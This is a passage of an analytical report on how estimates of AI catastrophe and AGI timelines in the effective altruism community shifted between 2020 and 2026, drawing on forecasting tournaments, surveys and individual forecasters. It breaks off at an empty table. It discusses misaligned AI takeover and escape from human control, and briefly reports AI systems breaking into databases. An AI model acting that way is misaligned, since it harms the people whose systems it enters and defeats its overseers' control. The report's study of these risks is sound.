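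| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 7 |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

Both camps thought AI would probably outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median prediction was 2045 in the worried camp and 2450 among the sceptics, who expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems widely. Several sceptics considered even their own low estimates of the risk alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

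A disagreement about whether something takes decades or centuries is very hard to settle with seven years of evidence. This disagreement also limited what most of the well-known critiques could achieve, because Garfinkel, Grace and David Thorstad argued mainly about goals, power and takeover. A worried reader could accept much of their argument and still expect AI to be running the world by 2045.

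### What the forecasts looked like by 2026

If the main disagreement is about speed, events since 2022 provide evidence about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| AI result | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
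|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Although the experts were more accurate about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because the experts had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing changes. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so a good record so far is not a reason to trust someone's p(doom), whether it is high or low.

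More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. It draws on a different project, a panel that the institute surveys regularly. In mid-2025 and again in April or May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel predicted how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months, without an organised debate. Most individuals changed little, though, with 74%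 staying within one point of their first answer.

The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts. They expect AI to reach 80% reliability by 2028 on software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030. Both groups give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. AGI means AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If it does arrive, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

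The 2026 results include no forecast of extinction or catastrophe, so it is unknown whether the superforecasters also became more worried about extinction. A simple calculation suggests that they should have, at least slightly. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with even odds that it comes by 2047 if it comes at all, implies a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at a little over 1.5% if AGI or something similar arrived by 2070. If that estimate still holds, their overall estimate should now be at least 40% × 1.5%, or 0.6%, compared with 0.38% in 2022. This is only a rough guide, because the definitions of AGI differ and the panels may not contain the same people.

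There are also signs that faster progress did not necessarily alarm them. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic said that AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 would barely change the risk, leaving it at 0.12%. In 2026, about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. The superforecasters could believe this and still see a small, or even growing, chance of disaster, but they are more optimistic than the experts despite now expecting AGI slightly sooner.

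## What surveys of the community show

Few effective altruists have published estimates under their own names, and those who have may not be typical. Anonymous surveys reach more people. Since 2020, at least three have collected estimates of the probability of catastrophe from people who work on AI risk, but the questions and the groups surveyed differed.

| Date | Who answered | What they gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
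|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 researchers (56%) | An existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | The same people | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 researchers (38%) | A drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| May 2021 | The same people | A drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
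| February 2026 | 59 people attending a summit (response rate unpublished) | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

### Two surveys nine months apart

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran the 2020 survey and published results in 2021. They wrote to researchers at a dozen organisations working on AI safety or governance, and to some independent researchers. Their broad definition of an AI catastrophe covered misuse, war, and even a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

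The researchers also asked respondents to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. One scenario, "Superintelligence", was close to the classic accident story. The others were several AI systems that had accidentally learned in training to seek influence, AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%. A respondent who gave the median answer to every question would therefore put the overall chance of the classic accident at only about 1%.

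Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field, which is the most direct survey evidence on whether critiques worked. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cited Ben Garfinkel among the people who had criticised the original scenarios. The result supports Garfinkel's recollection that belief in sudden jumps had declined, but it also relies on memory, and the respondents did not say what had changed their minds. Some may have come to think that another disaster would happen first.

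People could lose confidence in the classic story without lowering their total estimate of the risk. "Other scenarios" had the highest median estimate, 20%, and most of those that respondents described had no public write-up. Garfinkel had complained in 2018 that people's reasons for worrying were often unpublished and kept changing, which was still a fair description of the field two years later.

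Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who ran the 2021 survey, asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of the two reasons in the table. Answers varied widely. One person gave about 2% to both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%.

The 2020 question covers nearly everything in Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, and more, so it should have produced higher answers. Its median was 10%, while Bensinger's was 30%, nearly four times the odds. The two surveys drew on several of the same organisations and were nine months apart, a short time for so many people to become so much more worried.

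Part of the explanation is who replied. At least five of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI, where the median answer to the question about intentions was 70%. Only one person in the 2020 survey gave MIRI as their employer. But this can't be the full explanation, because the median in Bensinger's survey was still 26% after leaving out MIRI's staff and everyone who gave no affiliation.

The format of the question may also have affected the answers. Bensinger let people type any number, while the 2020 survey offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. Bensinger was known to think the risk was high and had just been arguing about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, so some respondents may have given answers closer to his or been keener to reply.

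The keeper of the database that listed Garfinkel's estimate was surprised that Bensinger's results were higher than most of the numbers in it. One possible reason is that people give lower numbers in public to avoid seeming strange. One researcher admitted noticing that they had done this in a couple of conversations, giving unusually low chances of powerful AI arriving soon. If the habit is common, estimates like Toby Ord's may be lower than what their authors believe. But the 2020 survey also let people answer privately, and its median was low, so embarrassment doesn't fully explain the difference.

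Bensinger compared his results with a guess he had made in 2017, that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his question about research. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, only 11 (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that his guess may also have been wrong at the time. Nobody had surveyed these researchers in 2017, so we can't tell whether their views had changed.

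### The 2026 summit

The next survey of leaders went to 45 invitees to a 2023 forum for people who shape the movement, and 41 replied. On average, respondents wanted 47% of the movement's resources to go towards reducing existential risk from AI, but the survey did not include a question about how large that risk was. Their answers were also not fully independent, since they rated how far their organisation's priorities deferred to Open Philanthropy at an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

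In February 2026, attendees at the Summit on Existential Security did give probabilities. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement and runs its conferences, holds this small event for leaders in work on existential risk. The published results cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, which the organisers acknowledged made the sample even less representative.

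The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the link was weak.

The question does not mention AI. Most respondents probably had AI mainly in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from technological progress more generally, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses, so the 25% is not purely an estimate of AI risk.

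Nobody answered below 5%, although Garfinkel's published estimates, David Thorstad's and those of the typical superforecaster are all lower than that. A survey with no sceptics in it can't show how many people the sceptics persuaded, though it can still show whether worried people disagree with one another.

### Why priorities shifted while estimates stayed high

The summit survey also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

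| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to take power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Making the future better, beyond merely surviving | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

The last result seems to favour the sceptics, who have disputed the risk of takeover by misaligned AI for years, but only very slightly. An average of −0.14 among 59 people means that the answers below zero outweighed those above it by about eight points in total, which could happen if just eight more people chose "less" than chose "more".

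The question was also about what to do next rather than how dangerous each problem is, so the answer depends partly on how neglected a problem is, as with Open Philanthropy's grants. If a thousand people work on a 20% risk of misaligned AI takeover and only fifty on a 5% risk of people seizing power with AI, a new recruit may well do more good working on the smaller risk.

Respondents may have interpreted the question differently. One commenter on the results suspected that some people wanted more for every problem, while others imagined dividing a fixed budget, where voting "more" for one problem requires voting "less" for another. If so, a slightly negative result for the problem that already gets the most attention is unsurprising.

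Some respondents may really have become less worried about misalignment. In their memos, some attendees wrote that researchers could solve the problem and had already reduced some of the worrying signs in current models, while others argued that today's models are misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous if the models were more capable. People with longer timelines leaned clearly towards spending less on misaligned AI, and people with shorter timelines leaned towards spending more. Respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of fourteen, while advocacy and policy work ranked near the top. Respondents might have left out technical research either because they think it is hopeless or because they think it is going well.

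To distinguish these views, the organisers would have had to ask for the probability of a misaligned takeover separately.

### Objections to the summit survey

The same commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, given them memos by some of the most prominent people who held it, polled them, and presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of serious thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

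One of the organisers accepted that they had selected heavily for a certain set of beliefs, and thought this fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter replied that many people who worry about existential risk do not share those beliefs, and listed MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and staff at Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these five groups were decently represented. Several of the missing people would probably have given very high estimates, so selection did not necessarily push the median up.

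The organiser gave a stronger defence on the reading list. Soon after the memos went online, the organisers began ranking them by attendees' votes, and memos about people misusing obedient AI were popular. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading much. The organiser didn't have the data to confirm this, though it would have been easy to record when each person answered and what they had read. In any case, the memos mostly argued about priorities, so they explain the enthusiasm about preventing human takeovers better than they explain the 25%.

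The unclear meaning of "disempowerment" is a more serious problem for interpreting the 25% figure. One respondent did not count a future without today's kind of human as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and the chance of disempowerment much higher, but noted that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives even now.

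Readers of the forum seem to share these doubts. In *Quick Polls on AGI Doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom. The poll is far too small to represent anyone else, but most respondents separated two outcomes that the summit's question combined. The probabilities of those outcomes can differ widely. An AI safety researcher who discussed the summit results gave AI takeover a 35% chance within ten years, and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Those figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

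The absence of people who doubt the risk matters most for judging whether the critics changed anyone's estimates. Someone who concludes that AI is not very dangerous has little reason to work on its risks, and even less to attend a summit about them. A successful critique can therefore make respondents to the next survey more worried on average, because the people it persuaded are no longer among them.

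Suppose a field has ten people, five who put the risk at 10% and five who put it at 40%, so a survey gives an average of 25%. A critic persuades three of the less worried people that the risk is only 1%, and they leave to work on something else. The average among the original ten has fallen to about 22%, but a survey of the seven who remain gives 31%. A reader who compared only the two survey averages would wrongly conclude that the critique had raised people's estimates.

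### The wider membership

The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveys a much broader group. In its *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report the views of about 1,850 people on how many resources each cause should get, from none to "top priority". AI risk tied with global health and poverty for first place. About 70% rated each of these a top or near-top priority, and 35% made AI a top priority, compared with 30% for global health.

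Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. In *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, AI risk was still third, just behind climate change. By 2024 climate change was near the bottom, while AI had risen steadily since the survey first included it. We would not expect this rise if the critiques had persuaded most members that AI was a minor danger.

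AI's higher rating doesn't show that members thought catastrophe was more probable. Pedersen and Moss found that people who gave AI a high priority were also more likely to care most about the very long-term future, to accept a low chance of success for a large benefit, and to be roughly neutral about risk. People with those values, like William MacAskill's longtermists, could put AI first even if they thought catastrophe was improbable. Agreement with the statement about the long-term future fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024 while AI's rating rose, so growing concern for the far future doesn't explain the rise well. Members may have come to think the danger was greater or closer, or that money could do more to reduce it.

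A change in membership could also explain some of the rise. About 3,000 people rated causes in the 2022 survey. Far fewer did in 2024, when roughly 650 made AI a top priority. If the same 650 had been the only ones to do so in 2022, their share would have risen from 22% to 35% without anyone changing their mind. The real effect was probably much smaller, but nobody can rule it out because the survey does not follow individuals.

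The more engaged respondents rated AI higher than the less engaged. This could be because spending time around worried people makes you worried, as Nuño Sempere suspected. The survey results would fit equally well if nobody's views had changed and people who found the arguments unconvincing had drifted away.

AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment, recruited about 250 effective altruists through forum posts and got a different ranking. On a five-point scale of how promising a cause was, respondents predicted that other members would give AI and existential risk an average of 4.43, but the actual average was 3.84, below the averages for global health and animal welfare. The company surveyed technical alignment researchers separately, which removed many of the people most likely to favour AI and may by itself have changed which cause came first.

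The mistaken prediction may matter more than the ranking. The most worried participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also overestimated how worried other people were. If members base their estimates partly on what they think other members believe, they may be deferring to a consensus that doesn't exist. Doubts could become common without anyone noticing, because each doubter would assume everybody else was still convinced.

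### Comparing one survey with another

The median rose from 10% in the 2020 survey to 25% at the 2026 summit, which triples the odds. But if the comparison starts with Bensinger's 2021 question about intentions, the median fell from 30% to 25%, which lowers the odds by about a fifth. There is no good reason to prefer either comparison. The summit question covered events before 2100 from any cause, the earlier questions had no such deadline, and different people answered.

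The 2020 and 2021 surveys are the most comparable pair because they drew on several of the same organisations, but their wording differs too much to show a trend. If the choice of question and respondents can produce a nearly fourfold difference in odds between surveys nine months apart, a threefold difference over five and a half years is very weak evidence that people changed their minds.

Nearly identical wording does not make two surveys comparable if they sample different kinds of people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly modified question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to poll the audience at an event at Harvard. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, while the median audience member, before the event, chose the range from 40% to 60%. AI had progressed for more than two years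 between the surveys, but much of the difference is probably due to the kind of person who attends such an event.

The Harvard study did do something that none of the community surveys has done. It matched 89 people's answers to the same questions before and after the event. Following the same people also makes small changes much easier to detect. If *s* is the spread of the answers (their standard deviation), *n* is the number of people and *r* is the correlation between each person's two answers, the uncertainty in the average change is:

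**standard error = s × √(2(1 − r) ÷ n)**

The estimates of the 59 people surveyed at the summit had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If the next summit surveyed 59 different people, the average would have to move by about nine points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If it surveyed the same 59 people, and their old and new estimates had a correlation of 0.8, a move of about four points would be enough.

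The organisers of a useful panel would have to keep surveying people who leave the field, since those are the people a critique is most likely to have persuaded. They would ask separately for the chance of AGI by a given date and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and distinguish extinction from a takeover that leaves people alive. They would also ask each person the reason for any change in their estimates. To separate the effect of critiques from that of news, they could send a new critique to a random half of the panel, survey everyone a month later, and then send it to the other half. Both halves would have lived through the same model releases, so any difference between their average changes, beyond what chance would produce, would be due to the critique.

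## Whether estimates followed news about AI capabilities

No survey followed the same effective altruists from GPT-3 in 2020 to the AI agents of 2026. The table shows the patchy record of individuals' estimates alongside the main critiques and capability news.

| Period | Capability news | Critiques and debates | Estimates of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | GPT-3 (June 2020) | Garfinkel's interview; Fodor's essay; reviews of Carlsmith's report | Ord, 10% (March 2020); Garfinkel, 0.1% to 1%; researchers' median, 10% (August 2020); Carlsmith, 5% (2021) |
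| January to October 2022 | Unexpectedly high scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge | Grace's list; the forecasting tournament | Carlsmith, over 10% (May); Beckstead, 15% if AGI arrives by 2070 (September) |
| November 2022 to June 2023 | ChatGPT (November); GPT-4 (March) | Sempere's post; Open Philanthropy's contest; the eight-week debate | Sempere, about 10%; Grace, 19%; worried debaters' median, 25% falling to 20% |
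| July 2023 to December 2024 | The first reasoning models (September 2024) | Superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report | Ord repeats 10% (February 2024) |
| 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July); Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers could leave to work alone (November) | Robins's debate with Shapira | Robins, about 3%; Karnofsky, about 50% if society stays reckless |
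| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February); AI disproves a conjecture by Erdős (May) | | Summit median, 25% (February); Robins, 17.42% |

Capability news does not appear to have driven these estimates. If it had, the biggest rises should have come just after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were released within four months of each other. Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate six months before ChatGPT, and Toby Ord repeated his estimate of one in ten a year after it. The worried debaters gave both of their answers after GPT-4, and their median fell. Robins's estimate rose during a year of striking AI progress, but mostly because he changed his method.

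Substantial estimates of the risk predate GPT-3. Ord published his estimate three months before the model's release. According to a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, 80,000 Hours in 2017 put the chance of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1% to 10%.

Few of the people Carlsmith saw become worried after trying GPT-4 would have published an estimate beforehand, though, so the record probably misses most of the change in their views. News about AI capabilities may have changed newcomers' minds much more than those of people who were already writing down probabilities in 2020.

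### Ajeya Cotra's timelines

News about AI capabilities had a much clearer effect on timelines. The best-documented case is that of Ajeya Cotra, who released a forecast in September 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra started from the amount of computation in a human brain, estimated how much more it would take to train an AI model of that size, and projected when somebody could afford it.

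She has given several forecasts since. The later ones in the table come from *AI Timelines*, a dialogue with two other forecasters, and from an interview with 80,000 Hours. The forecasts are for different milestones, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Transformative AI: 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| 2022 | Transformative AI: 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 |
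| November 2023 | AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs: median of 13 years, or about 2036 |
| February 2026 | AI that beats the best human experts at every remote computer task: probably the early 2030s |

The 2022 revision roughly tripled the odds of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra listed her reasons in rough order of importance, and progress in AI was near the bottom. The most important reason was that she now thought AI would be transformative if it could automate most AI research, whereas she had previously imagined AI that could automate science in general. For example, if developers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI assistants that made them ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

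She also thought that AI might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would make training much cheaper. Another reason was that she corrected an error, having underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Deep learning had continued to improve as models grew, but this raised her confidence only modestly because she had expected it. Some test scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted, and she was unsure how much weight to give them.

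Several of these changes came out of discussions with others, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the reviewer whose answer to Carlsmith's question was 65%. Cotra wrote that for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would have said they were too short. She admitted she had been less curious about their objections than she probably should have been. Her revision, like Carlsmith's that year, was partly a response to criticism, but the criticism came from people who expected more from AI than she did.

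Ajeya Cotra's revisions in 2026 do follow capability news. METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take on software tasks that the system completes about half the time. In January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best system would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and soon corrected this to about 12. The corrected estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. In March, Cotra raised her prediction to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

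She did not raise all her estimates. In January she had also given a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 AI systems would do AI research without needing human researchers. Other forecasters told her that this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought 10% was about right.

### Other people's timelines

Many other forecasters moved in the same direction, including AI researchers outside the movement. AI Impacts surveyed such researchers twice, 14 months apart, asking mostly the same questions. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the date by which respondents gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys. However, AI Impacts also expanded the sample from about 700 people to 2,778 and from two publication venues to six, so the change did not come entirely from people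 revising their views.

Timelines have also lengthened when progress seemed disappointing. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that by the end of 2025 many experts expected AGI later than they had a year earlier. AI agents were still unreliable, and the public considered GPT-5 a flop, although it was on trend. By July 2026, after the release of Opus 4.5, Wiblin had shortened his own timelines by about a year because useful agents had come early, AI companies' revenue had grown very quickly, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of test results from new models.

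A forecast can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI itself. One forecaster's median for AGI went from 2032 to 2031 and then to 2033 within eight months, and the last change followed corrections to a mathematical model. *Updating my AI timelines*, written after ChatGPT's release, attributes a shorter forecast to the writer's earlier ignorance of what language models could do, not to any major new ability in the latest model.

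At the February 2026 summit on existential risk, respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. AGI here meant AI and machines that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Nobody had asked this group the same question before, so we can't tell from the result how fast their timelines had shortened.

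### Why sooner need not mean more dangerous

None of the evidence that shortened Wiblin's timelines was about whether an advanced AI would have bad goals, or whether people could stop it if it did. Someone could accept all of it and raise only their unconditional estimate of catastrophe by a near date such as 2035.

This effect can add little more to estimates for a distant date. The latest median date for AGI that anyone gave in the summit survey was 2045, so most respondents presumably thought AGI very likely by 2100. Their estimates of the risk by 2100 must therefore have been close to their estimates of the risk if AGI is built. If someone gives AGI a 90% chance by 2100 and puts the total risk at 25%, becoming certain of AGI would raise the total only to about 28%. Any larger rise would require a new reason to think AGI is dangerous.

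One such reason is that people would have less time to prepare. *My AI vibes are shifting* combines several forecasts into a median of 2030 and considers this too short. Its author would be comfortable if humanity had a thousand years to get AI right but would want to stop building it now if it had only ten. Ord has pointed to other advantages of waiting, such as the chance that mass unemployment would turn voters against rapid progress.

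But AGI that arrives soon might be safer in some respects, because it would probably resemble today's language models, which learn from human writing and do much of their reasoning in readable English. In his summary of his interview with Ord, Wiblin suggests that if AGI has not come by the mid-2030s, it may require a conceptual breakthrough. Nobody knows whether a system based on such a breakthrough would share these features.

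The weak correlation (−0.25) between timelines and risk estimates in the summit answers suggests that people don't connect the two questions very tightly. Based on the squared correlation, differences in timelines could account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates in a simple linear model.

Cotra's January forecasts show how someone can take short timelines seriously without expecting immediate disaster. Beside her 10% chance of fully automated AI research in 2026, she gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would permanently escape human control that year. She said most of that 0.5% came from cases where automated research led quickly to much more powerful AI. Her numbers therefore imply at most about a 5% chance that such automation would lead to permanent loss of control before the end of December. (Her estimate over a longer period could be much higher.)

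### News that people should have expected

Even when a new model is relevant to the danger, its release should change an estimate only as much as it is surprising. Carlsmith worked out what this means for people who expect AI to keep improving.

A rational person can sometimes predict which way their own estimate will probably move, though many people think otherwise. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99% confident that their estimate will rise to 100%. This is consistent with the rules of probability, which require a current estimate to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probability. There is also a 1% chance that the estimate will fall to zero, so the average is still 99%.

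This puts a limit on how likely a large rise can be:

**chance that an estimate will grow x-fold ≤ 1 ÷ x**

Suppose your estimate is 2% and you think there is a 30% chance that it will one day be 10%. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 30% × 10%, or 3%. That is more than 2%, so the two beliefs are inconsistent. A fivefold rise can have at most a one-in-five chance. By the same reasoning, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

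Carlsmith's main example concerns a future model, GPT-6. You think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you would put the risk of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be:

**80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%**

While GPT-6 is far away, you might just say that the risk of AI catastrophe is 10%. Or you might consider separate cases but think too calmly about the frightening one, where GPT-6 is very clever, and put the risk in that case at 20% instead of 50%, for an overall estimate of 18%. If GPT-6 then turned out to be as clever as you expected, you would jump to 50%, even though you had learned little new.

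Someone could profit from this mistake. Suppose they ask you today to promise to sell them a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in the event of doom. You think it would be worth $20 if GPT-6 were scary smart, so you agree. When GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, you value the ticket at $50, but you have already promised to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith noticed himself making this kind of mistake on another subject. In April 2023 he saw a paper in which 25 artificial characters in a simulated town held a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he had not doubted it.

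Cotra's forecast of time horizons is a similar case with better data. She had assumed that they would double about twice a year, their long-run rate, but in 2025 they had doubled every three and a half months. At that pace, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 54 hours by the end of 2026, more than twice her January prediction, so she could have expected much of what surprised her in February. Wiblin did better when AI disproved the Erdős conjecture. He already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, so he did not change his timelines.

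Critics can make the same mistake by waiting for evidence they already think might appear. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe below 0.1% until the case for it appears in a journal like *Nature*. If the sceptic thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing within ten years, and would raise their estimate above 1% if it did, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

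### When growing worry is reasonable

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them toward what they already believe. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe unlikely should therefore expect to feel safer over time, and should be suspicious if they keep getting more worried.

The boat approaching a possible waterfall is an exception. The passenger's estimated chance of dying starts at 8% and will probably rise to 10%, because they will probably learn that there is a waterfall before they learn how big it is. A person who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be safe may be in the same position, because they will watch AGI get closer for years before they find out whether it is safe.

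This pattern depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. If passengers could hear from a distance whether the waterfall was big, most would be reassured early. AI is probably in between, since researchers can study weaker systems but may not learn from them how systems that are much stronger will behave.

How worried a passenger becomes also matters. If their estimate goes to 50% instead of 10%, they must have learned something else or not believed the original numbers.

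People should not apply these rules too strictly to their past numbers. Carlsmith imagines someone demanding your probability that the next president will be a potato. You say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. Formally, that revision is absurdly improbable, but you never had a precise belief to revise. A person who finds that an old estimate was careless should correct it, however unlikely the correction would have looked at the time. So we can't tell from a big jump alone whether someone learned something important or had picked a bad number before.

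### What people said had changed their minds

Personal accounts from the end of 2023 show that good news about governments could outweigh impressive new models. In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?*, a commenter who was about to join Britain's AI Safety Institute had lowered their estimate from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI more seriously than they had expected. Their timelines had not changed, because the only real surprise was GPT-4's ability to handle images as well as text.

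This person had also become less worried about misalignment and more worried about misuse in the next five years, because language models did not seem to pursue goals much unless somebody set them up to. That made training the models look less dangerous, but it did not make it look any safer to release them to people who might turn them into agents.

Another commenter in the thread said their estimate had fallen moderately for a similar reason. Worrying about AI had become respectable, and the commenter no longer feared that the AI safety community were cranks, since Geoffrey Hinton now supported them. The estimate would have fallen further if timelines had not also become shorter. The commenter already believed in the danger and took Hinton's support as a sign that more people would help. Someone who had doubted the danger would have had reason to raise their estimate instead.

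People disagree about how much such good news should change estimates. In another forum discussion, one participant argued that the most pessimistic people had badly underestimated how governments would respond to AI, and should take this as a sign that their whole way of thinking was too gloomy. Another participant replied, admitting to having been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, but thought it too early to say how much pessimism was right, since governments might still do something catastrophically counterproductive. That governments paid more attention to AI than expected is good evidence that they can act, but weaker evidence that they will act well.

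Some people attributed changes in their estimates to arguments rather than news. One commenter's estimate had fallen over a year, partly because they had come to think that AI systems could seek power to varying degrees and that training might keep this tendency weak. Katja Grace had made a similar point. The commenter also thought that developers could make models safer by choosing their training data carefully. Ord found language models' exposure to human values encouraging too, but he thought the models' overall effect on the risk was mixed.

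Robins's 2026 account has the most detailed numbers. Before adjusting for other people's opinions, his estimate rose from 37.5% to 42.2%, which raises the odds by about a fifth. He cited rapid progress and cases in which AI systems had done things that the systems themselves described as wrong, such as breaking into databases. But he had become more hopeful about stopping a dangerous system, because a series of smaller incidents had alarmed companies and governments. Many people in AI safety had feared there would be no such warnings.

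Capability news had a larger effect on how much he trusted other forecasters. Superforecasters had not expected AI's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and Robins thought they might be underestimating the danger as badly as they had underestimated the progress. He cut the weight he gave their estimate, 0.88% by 2050, from 80% to 60%:

**60% × 0.88% + 40% × 42.22% = 17.42%**

With the old weight of 80%, the same calculation gives about 9%. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI progress are a fair reason to trust them less on AI, but don't show that they were wrong about whether people could control it. Robins called the 60% largely arbitrary.

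Wiblin changed his view on AI policy without giving a probability of catastrophe. In 2023 he decided not to sign a well-known letter calling for a pause in AI development. By July 2026, with AGI apparently closer, he thought the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the downsides.

### The cases compared

The last column of the table uses the four hypotheses from the start of this report: estimates moved toward the critics, moved away from them, didn't move, or followed news about AI capabilities. Several people gave reasons that fit none of these, so the column lists their reasons instead.

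| Case | Direction | Timing | Stated reason | Best-supported hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
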